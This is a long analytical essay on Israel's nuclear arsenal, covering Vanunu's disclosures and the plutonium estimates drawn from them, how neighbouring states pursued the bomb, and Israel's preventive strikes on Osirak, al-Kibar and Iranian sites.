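Vanunu's notes support more than one production figure. He said that workers made nine plutonium "buttons" a week, each weighing 130 grams, for about 35 weeks a year. That comes to 40 kilograms. He also gave the flow of dissolved fuel through a part of the plant called Unit 14, where each litre contained about 0.175 grams of plutonium. At the standard flow of 20.9 litres an hour, working around the clock for 242 days, the plant would produce:

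20.9 litres × 0.175 grams × 24 hours × 242 days ≈ 21 kilograms a year

But Vanunu said that the flow was often well above standard. At 35 litres an hour, the same calculation gives 36 kilograms. Glaser and Miller reconcile this with the 40 kilograms of buttons by supposing, though Vanunu did not say so, that workers recovered about a tenth of the metal as scrap and cast it again.

### What later analysts kept

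Later analysts have generally accepted that Vanunu's information was genuine, but they disagree about the highest production figures.

| Analysis | Highest reactor power assumed | Plutonium per year at that power | Estimated total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Sunday Times*, 1986 | 150 MW | 40 kg | Enough for 100–200 weapons |
| Glaser and Miller, 2011 | 140 MW | 36 kg | 800 ± 125 kg by 2010 |
| Albright, 2015 | 70 MW | About 15–20 kg | 660 ± 115 kg by the end of 2014 |
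| Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin, 2021 | 86 MW | 20 kg | 830 ± 100 kg by the end of 2020 |

The main objection to 150 megawatts is that the reactor would have needed more cooling. Satellite images from 1971 and 2021 show the same cooling towers, although Israel could have improved the equipment inside them or added another cooling system. The core would also have needed far more fuel, or much more frequent refuelling than Vanunu described. Albright puts the maximum power at 70 megawatts, partly because an American official told him that government specialists thought it had probably never gone higher.

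The flow may have been high because the plant was catching up on a backlog of used fuel after a long shutdown. Glaser and Miller doubt that a backlog could have lasted all the years Vanunu worked there.

The most careful reconstruction is Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin's *Plutonium and Tritium Production in Israel’s Dimona Reactor, 1964–2020* (2021). They judge the figure of 35 to 40 kilograms of plutonium a year "most likely incorrect" and estimate about 20. They suggest that some of the buttons contained old plutonium that Israel was recasting for newer weapons, which Vanunu would not have known.

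Their best evidence for the lower figure comes from Vanunu himself. He said the fuel rods were two inches (5.08 centimetres) thick, while American visitors in 1961 had recorded 3.56 centimetres. The thicker rods would roughly double the uranium in the core, to about 17 tonnes. Vanunu also said that fuel stayed in the reactor for three months, which allows three loads a year with time for maintenance. To make 20 kilograms of plutonium a year at the concentration he reported, Israel would have had to process about 51 tonnes of uranium, or 17 tonnes a load, which matches the estimate for the thicker rods. Making 36 kilograms a year would have required about 30 tonnes a load, too much for the reactor vessel.

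The match makes it likely that Vanunu accurately reported what he saw, and that the error came from treating every button as new plutonium. It is not conclusive, because the model also depends on the assumptions that Israel used slightly enriched fuel and upgraded the cooling.

The uncertainty about Israel's present stock comes mostly from the decades after Vanunu left, for which Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin had no new information about how the reactor operated. Their estimated total falls from 1,070 kilograms to 830 if Israel halved production in 1997, and to 730 if it did so in 1987. Kristensen and Korda think Vanunu's punishment has discouraged other insiders from talking, which may be one reason this information is still missing.

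### Abduction, trial and restrictions

Israel learned of Vanunu's plans before the newspaper published. Prime Minister Shimon Peres, who had negotiated the reactor's purchase three decades earlier, wanted him back without a quarrel with the British government, so agents of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, set out to lure him out of Britain. One of them, posing as an American tourist called Cindy, befriended him in London and persuaded him to fly to Rome with her on 30 September 1986. Other agents drugged him there and took him to a ship bound for Israel. He was still at sea when the *Sunday Times* story appeared.

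Israel did not admit holding him until November. Vanunu later wrote the location of his abduction on his palm and pressed his hand against the window of a police van to show reporters.

A Jerusalem court tried Vanunu behind closed doors from August 1987. In March 1988 it convicted him of treason, espionage and collecting secret information, and sentenced him to 18 years in prison. He spent more than 11 of those years in solitary confinement. Eurozine's *Mordechai Vanunu* says his first cell had no natural light and that a fluorescent tube stayed on day and night for two and a half years.

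Vanunu left prison on 21 April 2004, but the government barred him from leaving Israel, approaching embassies or speaking to foreigners without permission. The army based some of the restrictions on emergency regulations from British rule. Human Rights Watch (2004) objected that the court that sentenced him had not provided for further punishment. He went back to prison for three months in 2010 for contact with foreigners, and Amnesty International's *Israel* (2010) called the restrictions arbitrary. In 2015 he married a Norwegian professor and applied to join her in Norway, but Israel refused.

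The Israeli government says that Vanunu still knows undisclosed secrets and wants to reveal them. The Supreme Court accepted this in July 2004 (reported by VOA) and again in December 2019. Barnaby had disputed the claim in a sworn statement, described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Physicists Speak Up for Mordechai Vanunu* (2004), saying that Vanunu had only a technician's knowledge and that Israel would have changed its weapon designs considerably since 1985.

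Barnaby's argument is stronger on weapon designs than on other things Vanunu might know, since he could still name former colleagues. But Vanunu left Dimona more than 40 years ago, and outsiders cannot check the state's claim because the evidence for it is secret. In July 2024 Vanunu announced that Israel had renewed the restrictions for another year. Hall reported in September 2026 that Vanunu still could not leave the country or speak freely to foreigners.

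### Traitor or whistleblower?

The political scientist Gerald Steinberg makes the case for prosecuting Vanunu in *The Vanunu Myths and Israeli Deterrence Policy* (Jerusalem Center for Security and Foreign Affairs, 2004). He argues that Vanunu broke the terms of his employment and sold information to journalists. In Steinberg's view, a whistleblower exposes corruption or lawbreaking so that the authorities can act on it, but Vanunu never claimed that Israel's Atomic Energy Commission had acted illegally. Steinberg says Vanunu just disagreed with the policy and tried to override elected governments. He also cites a 2002 survey in which a large majority of Israelis supported the nuclear policy.

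Vanunu told interrogators shortly before his release that he was neither a traitor nor a spy and had only wanted the world to know what was happening. His supporters can answer Steinberg's democratic argument by pointing to censorship. Israelis could not properly debate or consent to a nuclear policy whose basic facts their government hid from them. The survey suggests that many would have consented, but it took place 16 years after Vanunu made some of those facts public.

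Steinberg is right that Israel broke no promise under the NPT, which it had never joined. But Israel had given Norway and the United States assurances of peaceful use, and Vanunu's evidence showed that it had misled both governments. It is therefore reasonable to call him a whistleblower, even on a fairly narrow definition.

That claim does not settle whether Israel was entitled to prosecute him. Almost any state would prosecute an employee who photographed its weapons plant and gave the pictures to a foreign newspaper. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Israel Should Allow Vanunu to Emigrate*, two American physicists accept that he broke Israeli law but argue that he should be free to leave. His abduction, his years of isolation and the restrictions on him after he completed his sentence are much harder to defend than the prosecution.

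### Why proof did not change policy

The *Sunday Times* comparison implies that earlier estimates had put the arsenal at 10 to 20 weapons. Later specialists thought the newspaper had overcorrected. Kristensen and Norris (2014) called many public claims about the arsenal's size exaggerated and estimated about 80 warheads, close to today's figure of 90. Their estimate is still several times the earlier one, although Israel may have built some of those warheads after 1986.

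Government policy hardly changed. Israel kept its policy of opacity, even though kidnapping Vanunu had helped authenticate his story. Steinberg thinks Israel might have done better to ignore and ridicule him. The United States kept sending aid and did not press Israel to disarm, and European governments continued to treat the arsenal as unacknowledged.

Part of the explanation is that Vanunu's disclosures were less new to governments than to the public. The CIA had concluded in the 1970s that Israel had nuclear weapons, and Hall notes that informed people in Washington and London already knew much of what Vanunu revealed. American leaders had knowingly tolerated the programme, so better evidence that it existed gave them no new reason to stop.

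Vanunu's evidence in the *Sunday Times* also created no duty to act, so American officials could believe all of it and still decline to comment. The IAEA could not demand entry to Dimona, because Israel was outside the NPT. The Glenn Amendment penalised nuclear explosions, and Vanunu had not reported one. Under the 1969 understanding, Israel was expected not to test or declare its weapons, and a technician's disclosure was neither a test nor a government declaration.

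Even Norway, which had a right to act on the evidence, achieved little. It invoked its heavy-water agreement after the story appeared, but Israel never allowed it to inspect.

The case weakens Kissinger's 1969 warning about public knowledge of the arsenal. After 1986 anyone could read a detailed description of Israel's bomb factory, and Moscow did not give Arab states the nuclear guarantee Kissinger had feared. But Soviet policy had changed by then, and other governments could still treat the weapons as officially unconfirmed. An Israeli announcement would have removed that option, so Vanunu's disclosure is only weak evidence of how those governments would have reacted to one.

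## Did neighbouring states seek the bomb because Israel had it?

Strategists have long expected nuclear weapons to spread through a "nuclear domino effect", in which one country's bomb frightens its enemies into building their own. Sir John Cockcroft, a leading figure in Britain's nuclear programme, warned in 1968 that three new nuclear powers in the 1970s might lead to ten more in the 1980s and thirty in the 1990s, as Walsh recounts in *Bombs Unbuilt* (2001). Nearly sixty years after Israel assembled its first nuclear weapons, no other country in the Middle East has any, but five have taken steps towards acquiring them.

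Critics of the allies' tolerance blame Israel's bomb for neighbouring states' attempts to get their own, while defenders think Israel's silence about its arsenal kept those states from going further. The United States may also deserve some credit, if it held them back.

| State | Main effort | Furthest point reached | Joined the NPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Egypt | 1960–67 | A small research reactor and a letter of intent for a large one | 1981 |
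| Iraq | 1973–91 | Small amounts of low-enriched uranium and work on a bomb design | 1969 |
| Libya | 1970–2003 | A few working centrifuges and a warhead design | 1975 |
| Syria | About 2001–07 | A reactor close to completion | 1969 |
| Iran | Mid-1980s onwards | Weapon design work until 2003, and later uranium enriched to 60 per cent | 1970 |
| Saudi Arabia | No known weapons programme | Plans for nuclear power, possibly with enrichment | 1988 |

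### Egypt's brief attempt

Egypt wanted the option of a bomb before Dimona existed. When Egypt founded its atomic agency in 1955, the agency's first head, Ibrahim Hilmy Abdel Rahman, asked whether to aim for weapons. His superiors told him to work on peaceful uses for the time being but to keep a military option open.

Egypt also had early warning of Israel's project. In 1959 an Egyptian physicist at an American laboratory reported that Israelis were working in its plutonium group, and Amin Howeidy, later a defence minister, sent planes to photograph Dimona. Cairo still gave nuclear weapons a low priority. Israel's public admission of the reactor had much more effect. Two days after Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion confirmed it in December 1960, President Gamal Abdel Nasser vowed that Egypt would get a bomb too, "at any price". He promoted Salah Hedayat, the agency's director, to run a new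 science ministry, and Egypt began asking for help abroad:

- In January 1961 it proposed a joint Arab nuclear programme on Egyptian soil, with other Arab states paying. The Arab monarchies, which saw Nasser as a threat, showed little enthusiasm.
- By 1962 it had asked India for help, probably with reprocessing. Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru said that India depended on Canadian assistance and could not pass on sensitive technology.
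- In 1963 Nasser asked the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, for a reactor. According to Nasser's confidant Mohamed Heikal, he told Khrushchev that he wanted nuclear technology but not bombs.
- Gregory (1995), in *Egypt's Nuclear Program*, cites reports that Egypt asked the Soviet Union for nuclear weapons in 1965 and China in 1967. Both refused.

Accounts differ on how seriously Egypt pursued a bomb. BESA Center's *Egypt's Nuclear Deal with Russia* (2018) cites a 1995 interview in which Hedayat said Egypt had run a military nuclear programme from the early 1960s until Nasser died in 1970. Walsh, who interviewed Hedayat the same year, concluded that the agency did no official work on a bomb, although Hedayat hoped to match Israel's capability. What Egypt built fits Walsh's account better. Its only reactor, supplied by the Soviet Union, produced 2 megawatts, less than a tenth of Dimona's stated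 power.

Egypt was slow to buy a bigger reactor. West German engineers proposed one early in 1961 and were still waiting for an answer in July. Egypt did not invite bids until September 1964. It wanted a natural-uranium reactor, the best kind for making plutonium, but chose an American light-water design because the price was better.

By then Hedayat had left the agency. He lost his ministry in a political quarrel in 1964 and faced a revolt by his own scientists, and his chief rival replaced him in 1965. Egypt was also running short of foreign currency and had up to a third of its army fighting in Yemen. It signed a letter of intent for the American reactor in 1966 and asked Washington for a $100 million loan, which Washington refused. Israel's victory in June 1967 ended the project. Gregory points out that Nasser had never backed it the way he backed Egypt's missile programme.

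Egypt signed the NPT in 1968 and ratified it in February 1981, although Israel had not joined and the Dimona reactor was still running. Egypt wanted nuclear power stations, and its leaders had concluded that suppliers would not sell them to a country outside the treaty. The United States signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with Egypt four months after the ratification. Egypt had also made peace with Israel in 1979, which gave it less reason to want a bomb.

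### Iraq and Saddam Hussein's plan for a long war

The best evidence that Israel's bomb made another leader want one comes from Iraq. After the 2003 invasion, the United States captured millions of Iraqi state records, including transcripts of Saddam Hussein's private meetings. Brands and Palkki used these records to reconstruct his reasoning in *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb* (2011).

Saddam told military officials in 1978 that if Arab armies attacked Israel, Israel would threaten them with an atomic bomb and they would have to stop. If the Arabs had a bomb too, he said, they could answer the threat and keep fighting with conventional weapons. In a closed meeting on 27 March 1979, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Why Did Saddam Want the Bomb?* (2011), he said Iraq should press the Soviet Union for a single weapon so that it could fight a "patient war" and slowly take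 back the land Israel had captured in 1967. He expected the larger Arab armies to outlast Israel's.

Brands and Palkki conclude that Saddam wanted the bomb mainly for attack, though he also thought it would make Iraq safer. This complicates both sides of the argument over Israel's arsenal. The arsenal gave Saddam a reason to seek a bomb, as critics would expect, but only because it deterred him from a war he wanted to fight.

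The records do not prove that Israel's arsenal started the Iraqi programme. Iraq bought its first research reactor in the late 1950s, and the work sped up when Saddam took charge of the atomic energy committee in 1973, five years before the earliest of these statements. In 1981 he named Iran as a danger alongside Israel, and he thought a bomb would support Iraq's claim to lead the Arab world. He would probably have wanted a bomb even if Israel had not had one.

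Iraq had the money to seek a bomb of its own. France sold it a 40-megawatt reactor and highly enriched fuel, and Italy supplied shielded rooms for handling radioactive material, where Iraqi scientists could have separated plutonium. By 1980 Iraq was reportedly within a few years of a simple bomb. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor in June 1981, and Iraq turned to enriching uranium in secret. Israel's official silence seems not to have affected Saddam's thinking, since he took it for granted that Israel had the bomb.

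### Libya and Syria

Heikal wrote that Libya sent its second-in-command to China in 1970 to ask for a bomb, and that the Chinese politely refused. From 1997 Libya bought uranium-enrichment centrifuges from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. It also obtained a warhead design but never produced enriched uranium.

Muammar Gaddafi, the Libyan ruler, said in 1987 that the Arabs needed an atomic bomb until they had liberated Palestine. He also had reason to fear the United States, which had bombed Tripoli the year before. In December 2003 he gave up Libya's nuclear weapons programme in return for better relations with Washington and London. Israel's arsenal had not changed, so it cannot have been enough on its own to make him continue the programme.

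Syria was secretly building its reactor with North Korean help when Israel destroyed it in 2007. The obvious motive is deterrence, because Syria had lost the Golan Heights and could not match Israel's conventional forces. This is an inference, since historians have no Syrian records like those from Baghdad.

### Iran's changing reasons

Iran's first large nuclear programme, under the Shah in the 1970s, had little to do with fear of Israel. The two countries were quiet partners and worked together on a missile. The Shah wanted Iran to be the leading power in the Gulf, and in 1974 a French magazine quoted him as saying that Iran would have nuclear weapons sooner than people thought. His government denied the remark.

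Iraq was the main reason Iran sought a nuclear option in the 1980s. Iraq invaded Iran in 1980 and used chemical weapons against Iranian troops for years, while other governments did little to stop it. Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, a wartime leader and later president, said in a 2015 interview that Iran had wanted a nuclear option in case its enemy got the bomb and used it. Iran bought its first centrifuge designs in 1987, during the war.

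The United States became a greater danger to Iran after defeating Iraq in 1991 and stationing more forces in the Gulf. Israel's arsenal mattered to Iranian leaders too. In a 2001 sermon, Rafsanjani said that Israel's advantage would disappear if the Muslim world had similar weapons. The IAEA concluded in 2015 that Iran had run a coordinated effort to develop a weapon until the end of 2003. That year the United States overthrew Saddam, which removed Iran's old enemy and put an American army on its border. Either change could have persuaded Tehran to stop. In a 2007 estimate, American intelligence agencies attributed the halt to international pressure.

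Israel has since become a much more direct threat to Iran, through sabotage, the killing of Iranian scientists and the air attacks of 2025 and 2026. It used no nuclear weapons in any of these, so an Iranian leader could want a bomb to prevent more such attacks even if Israel had no nuclear arsenal.

### Saudi Arabia and the 2026 agreement

Saudi Arabia has had no known nuclear weapons programme in the decades since Israel got the bomb, and it has publicly threatened to build one only if Iran does. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman told CBS in 2018 that if Iran developed a nuclear weapon, his country would follow as soon as possible. He gave Fox News a similar warning in 2023. He may have meant partly to make Washington press Iran harder. Still, the warnings suggest that Saudi leaders worry less about who has a bomb than about who might use one against them. Iran is their main regional rival,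 while the United States protects both Saudi Arabia and Israel.

In July 2026 the Saudi and American energy ministers signed a civilian nuclear agreement and a separate bilateral safeguards agreement (World Nuclear News' *Saudi Arabia, USA sign nuclear agreements* (2026) reports both). President Donald Trump sent the package to Congress on 24 July. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), from a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states, describes its main terms:

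- The agreement lasts 30 years.
- It could allow uranium enrichment in Saudi Arabia, depending on a two-year joint study of whether that would make commercial sense.
- It does not require the Additional Protocol, the IAEA's stronger inspection agreement, which Washington usually expects. The bilateral safeguards cover only facilities under the agreement, so other Saudi nuclear sites would fall outside them.

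Trump has said that cooperation will go ahead only if Saudi Arabia joins the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states established relations with Israel, but the text of the cooperation agreement contains no such condition. On 3 December AGSI expected the agreement to take effect later that month. The Democrats, who won both houses of Congress in November, could still obstruct it.

Opponents of the American nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia fear that it could start an arms race (de Guzman, 2026, *U.S. Reaches Landmark Nuclear Deal With Saudi Arabia*). Their main concern is enrichment, because the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or material for a bomb. The United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment in its 2009 agreement with the United States, but it has a right to ask for new terms if a neighbour gets better ones. But a Saudi programme that depended on American companies would give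 Washington influence that it never had over Nasser's programme in Egypt.

### What research on nuclear dominoes has found

To test the domino theory, the political scientist Nicholas Miller examined how other governments reacted to China's first nuclear test in October 1964. The Dish's *Our War Against Nuclear War* (2014) quotes his finding that India, Japan, Taiwan and Australia all began moving towards an arsenal. Only India got one. Miller gives much of the credit for stopping the other three to American policy, which he thinks was driven by officials' fear that the bomb would spread.

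Before 1964, some US officials were willing to help friendly countries get the bomb. Miller (2015), in *Nuclear Dominoes, US Nonproliferation Policy, and the NPT*, cites a 1961 State Department proposal to help India test one before China did. He argues that after the Chinese test in 1964, Washington decided it could not keep its enemies from getting the bomb unless it also opposed its friends' efforts. Israel does not fit this pattern well, since Nixon accepted its bomb only five years later.

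A reviewer in a roundtable published by ISSF, a forum for security scholars, doubted that 1964 was such a sharp break. Miller's own evidence partly supports this doubt. In 1959, President Dwight Eisenhower told advisers that he could imagine nothing worse than Israel and Egypt both having nuclear weapons.

Australia is also a doubtful example of one country's bomb prompting another to seek its own. Walsh found that Australia's military was lobbying for a bomb in the 1950s, before China tested one, and that the government's interest fell in the two years after the Chinese test, when its treasury objected to the cost. Interest rose again in 1968 under a new prime minister who favoured nuclear weapons. Whether Australia appears to have reacted to China therefore depends on which years a researcher examines.

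Walsh tested fifteen proposed causes against 132 nuclear decisions and outcomes in Australia and Egypt. Growing threats sometimes prompted a move towards the bomb, but both countries gave up the option while they still faced nuclear-armed adversaries. Superpower pressure explained particularly little. Rivalry between government departments and membership of the NPT explained more, though more clearly for Australia than for Egypt. Neither country built a bomb, so the study is better evidence of why governments stop than of why some build one.

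Statistical studies include many more countries, but their results are fragile. In *Examining explanations for nuclear proliferation*, Bell (2016) re-ran earlier analyses with many combinations of the proposed causes and tested how well they predicted cases left out of the calculation. Most of the causes were not consistently linked to proliferation, and the models predicted little better than a very simple one. CSIS, a Washington research centre, gives some reasons for this fragility: governments hide their programmes, few countries have acquired the bomb, and reclassifying a handful of events can change the result. Such methods cannot settle whether states generally seek the bomb because a rival has it, let alone whether Israel's neighbours did.

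### The bomb, the silence and American pressure

The evidence shows that Israel's bomb encouraged other programmes. Saddam said so in private, and Egypt looked much harder for help once Dimona became public knowledge. But Egypt and Iraq had both taken an interest in nuclear technology earlier, and Iran had other enemies, so no programme can be traced to Israel's arsenal alone.

The effect of Israel's silence is much harder to measure, because Israel has never declared its arsenal. The closest thing to a test is Egypt's behaviour in 1959 and 1960. Egyptian officials already suspected what Dimona was for, but Nasser reacted strongly only after Ben-Gurion publicly confirmed that Israel was building a reactor. This supports Kissinger's view that publicity is dangerous in itself, though Nasser may have been responding to better information. Mordechai Vanunu's disclosures in 1986 led to no known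 Egyptian attempt to build a bomb, but by then Egypt was at peace with Israel and a member of the NPT.

American pressure is easier to trace, though mostly outside the region. Miller, in *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, argues that the threat of losing American economic and military support has deterred many countries from seeking the bomb since the late 1970s. Iraq, Libya, Syria and revolutionary Iran had little such support to lose. Washington also did little to stop Nasser. It refused him a loan, but his reactor project was already failing by then. The Soviet Union probably did more to stop him by turning down an Egyptian request for reprocessing laboratories in the 1950s. American influence on Egypt grew after the mid-1970s and may have helped keep it from trying again.

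Egypt is the hardest case for both critics of Israel's arsenal and defenders of its opacity. Critics have to explain why Egypt, which fought Israel five times between 1948 and 1973 and knew about Dimona early, gave up seeking a bomb and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Defenders can't easily credit opacity for that restraint, because Nasser spoke openly about an Israeli bomb, and his feuding officials, lack of money and defeat in 1967 are enough to explain why Egypt never built one.

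The years from 1967 to 1970 would be the most revealing, because Israel had the bomb by then and Nasser could have tried to revive his programme. Walsh had to work from foreign archives and what Egyptian officials remembered some thirty years later. Egyptian minutes from that period might show whether Israel's silence made it easier for Nasser to do nothing, or whether he lacked the means to do more.

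## Did preventive strikes protect or weaken the treaty? Osirak, al-Kibar and Iran

Israel has bombed nuclear sites in three countries that took steps towards a bomb: Iraq in 1981, Syria in 2007 and Iran since 2025. All three belonged to the NPT at the time, and Israel has never joined. Supporters of the attacks say that Israel enforced the treaty when nobody else would. Opponents say that Israel, while hiding its own arsenal, made membership look worthless by bombing members' sites, including some that IAEA inspectors were monitoring.

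Strategists call these attacks preventive because they aim to remove a danger that may be years away, whereas a pre-emptive attack is meant to stop an enemy who is about to strike.

| | Osirak, 1981 | Al-Kibar, 2007 | Iran, 2025–26 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main target | French-built research reactor, not yet running | Secret reactor, not yet running | Three working enrichment plants |
| Under IAEA safeguards? | Yes | No, Syria had not declared it | Yes |
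| American response | Condemned the raid and held back jets for two months | Stayed silent for seven months | Joined the attack |
| What the target did next | Built a much larger secret programme | Did not rebuild | Kept inspectors out of the bombed sites |

### Osirak, 7 June 1981

Iraq first asked France for a gas-graphite reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year, according to *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* (Reiter, 2005). France refused but in 1975 agreed to sell a research reactor cooled by ordinary water, which was much worse at making plutonium. It was a 70-megawatt model, but a modification limited it to 40.

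According to the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*, Iraq accepted IAEA inspections, cameras around the reactor core, seals on the fuel and French managers until 1989. France promised to withhold new fuel if Iraq misused the reactor.

Israel failed to persuade France to cancel the sale. In April 1979 saboteurs bombed the warehouse in southern France where the reactor core was awaiting shipment, and assassins later killed three scientists working on the project. Israel was probably responsible for both. When Prime Minister Menachem Begin proposed an air strike in October 1980, his deputy and his head of military intelligence doubted that Iraq could build a bomb. Begin overruled them, and eight F-16s later destroyed the reactor in under two minutes. He had wanted to attack before it started operating, because bombing a running reactor could spread radiation.

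#### What the reactor could have made

Estimates of the reactor's plutonium output differed widely. The last column divides the IAEA's benchmark of 8 kilograms for one weapon by each figure.

| Estimate | Plutonium per year (kg) | Years to make 8 kg |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIA, 1983 | 1 | 8 |
| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | 2 | 4 |
| France | 4 | 2 |
| Israel | 8 | 1 |

The CIA thought Iraq could produce 10 kilograms of plutonium a year by surrounding the reactor core with a blanket of uranium, but it expected that inspectors or French staff would probably notice. Reiter reports that making enough plutonium for one bomb would have required moving radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. It would also have used extra fuel, which Iraq had to get from France.

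Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, argued that Iraq could cheat between inspections or invent reasons to keep inspectors out. Iraq had already excluded them for a few months after an Iranian air raid in 1980. Israel had particular reason to distrust inspections because it had hidden a reprocessing plant from American visitors at Dimona. But the Americans spent about a day a year at Dimona, while French technicians worked at Osirak continuously and their government controlled the fuel. Cheating would have been easier after 1989, when the French managers could leave.

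The raid also did not destroy the material that Iraq could have used soonest for a bomb. France had delivered about 12 kilograms of highly enriched uranium fuel in 1980, a little under half the IAEA's benchmark for a uranium bomb. Shortly before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq tried and failed to turn its safeguarded fuel into a weapon.

#### A mild American penalty

On 10 June 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig told Congress that Israel might have broken its agreement to use American aircraft only for defence. According to JTA's *Pundits Ponder Next Move by Reagan Administration*, he also suspended delivery of four F-16s. Nine days later the United States joined a unanimous UN Security Council vote for *Resolution 487* (1981). The resolution condemned the Osirak raid as a serious threat to the whole safeguards system and stated that Iraq deserved redress. It also called on Israel to put its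 own nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards, but set no deadline or penalty.

Haig wanted to condemn Israel harshly but "draw the line on punishment", according to the Wilson Center's *The Israeli Raid Against the Iraqi Reactor*, which is based on declassified documents. Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger wanted a tougher response. The administration softened after learning that Israel had given President Carter's officials clear signs that it might attack. In August it released the jets, by then 14 F-16s and two F-15s. JTA's *Israeli Envoy Denies Deal Was Made to Lift Embargo on Planes* reports that Haig reached no conclusion on whether Israel had broken the agreement and asked for no promise about future attacks.

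The United States then took Israel's side at the IAEA. When the agency's members rejected the credentials of Israel's delegation in September 1982, the Americans walked out and did not fully return until February 1983. Washington stayed away from the agency longer than it had withheld the jets. Israel never accepted the safeguards that Resolution 487 called for, and the UN General Assembly later complained in *Resolution 41/12* that Israel had not promised to refrain from further attacks either.

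#### Iraq's secret programme

The Norwegian scholar Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer interviewed Iraqi nuclear scientists after the 2003 invasion and found that Iraq's nuclear work before the Osirak raid was in a state of "drift", without consistent political direction or suitable facilities. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer 2011) argues that the attack triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before.

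Saddam Hussein brought the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar back from detention in September 1981. He asked Jafar why Israel could have nuclear weapons when Iraq could not, and told him Iraq needed something to deter Israel. Reiter reports that the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the NPT so that inspectors could confirm the loss of Osirak while the real work went on elsewhere.

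Iraq turned to enriching uranium. One method used magnets to bend beams of uranium atoms. The lighter uranium-235 curves more sharply, so it can be collected separately. Iraq also obtained centrifuge technology from West Germany and had one working centrifuge by August 1990. Jafar expected enough uranium for a bomb by 1993 or 1994.

Defenders of the raid reply that it removed Iraq's quickest route to a bomb. In Reiter's account, Jeremy Tamsett argues that losing the reactor pushed Iraq into uranium enrichment, which was harder, and that Iraq still had no bomb in 1991. The CIA's *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983) also called the raid a significant setback, but said it probably left Iraq's long-range ambitions unchanged. Braut-Hegghammer accepts that enrichment took more time. Reiter answers that Osirak would not have given Iraq a bomb by 1991 either, because France would have cut off the fuel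 and Iraqi scientists had not yet solved the problems of weapon design.

Reiter has the stronger argument, since the supposedly quick route to a bomb depended on a reactor where many French technicians worked. But Saddam already wanted nuclear weapons by 1978, according to the captured Iraqi records, so the raid did not create that ambition. The scientists who described a drifting programme may also have wanted to make their earlier work sound innocent. The raid more likely turned an existing wish into a well-funded secret effort.

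Other countries also lost sight of what Iraq was doing, and the scale of its secret work shocked inspectors in 1991. Even the American bombing that year missed important parts of it, which inspectors with authority to destroy equipment later eliminated. A State Department assessment had warned in August 1981 that the Osirak raid might do more harm than good, according to The Independent's *Israel’s 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021).

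### Al-Kibar, 6 September 2007

Syria was building its reactor in the eastern desert without telling the IAEA, so no inspector had seen it. Nuclear Engineering International compares it to the gas-cooled, graphite-moderated reactor at Yongbyon that made plutonium for North Korea's bombs. Michael Hayden, then CIA director, said in 2008 that the Syrian reactor could have made enough plutonium for one or two weapons within a year of reaching full power.

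Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb the reactor. Bush refused, because American intelligence had found no plant for separating plutonium and had little confidence that the reactor belonged to a weapons programme. Israel then destroyed it alone.

The United States published its evidence in April 2008. Photographs taken inside the building showed a reactor core like the one at Yongbyon, and a separate photograph showed a North Korean nuclear official with the head of Syria's atomic energy commission. The evidence of North Korean help is strong, although most of it came from intelligence agencies and Syria denied having a reactor.

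Israel did not officially admit the attack on al-Kibar until March 2018. Its leaders hoped that if they said nothing, President Bashar al-Assad could avoid retaliating. He did not retaliate, and said that Israel had hit an unused military building. His restraint is some of the best evidence for the reasoning behind opacity, though he also had reason to be cautious because Israel's forces were much stronger than his.

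#### The IAEA's finding

Syria cleared the ruins at al-Kibar and put up a new building there. It let International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors visit once, in June 2008, and then stopped cooperating. The inspectors found particles of processed uranium, which Syria attributed to Israeli munitions. In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the destroyed building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared. "We had obtained enough information to draw a conclusion," Director General Yukiya Amano said, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports Syria over undeclared reactor*. The IAEA's board referred Syria to the UN Security Council that June, but the Council took no action.

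#### Why Syria did not rebuild

Syria depended on North Korea for the reactor, and after 2007 foreign intelligence agencies were watching for a second attempt. The Arms Control Association treats al-Kibar as a case where bombing can work because the target lacks the scientific capacity to start again. Syria's civil war began in 2011, and Islamic State fighters later held the area around the site. They might have captured the reactor if it had survived.

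In *Israel's preemptive war could finally push Iran to go nuclear*, Chellaney (2025) argues that the al-Kibar strike delayed Syria's nuclear ambitions without ending them. The IAEA (2012) could not establish the purpose of three other suspect sites, and inspectors who returned in 2024 found processed uranium at one of them. That finding makes a wider Syrian project more likely, but there is no sign of a second reactor.

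### Iran, June 2025 to November 2026

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and American bombers joined on 22 June. American intelligence had said that March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. Iran had nevertheless enriched uranium far beyond what a power station needs, including 440.9 kilograms at 60 per cent. The IAEA's benchmark of 25 kilograms for a weapon counts only the uranium-235, so the stock was enough for about ten:

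440.9 kg × 0.60 ÷ 25 kg ≈ 10.6

Further enrichment to 90 per cent, the usual level for weapons, would have been a short step.

The June strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). Iran has not said what happened to the uranium, and the IAEA has been unable to check. Before the strikes, the agency knew how much there was and aimed to verify such material every month.

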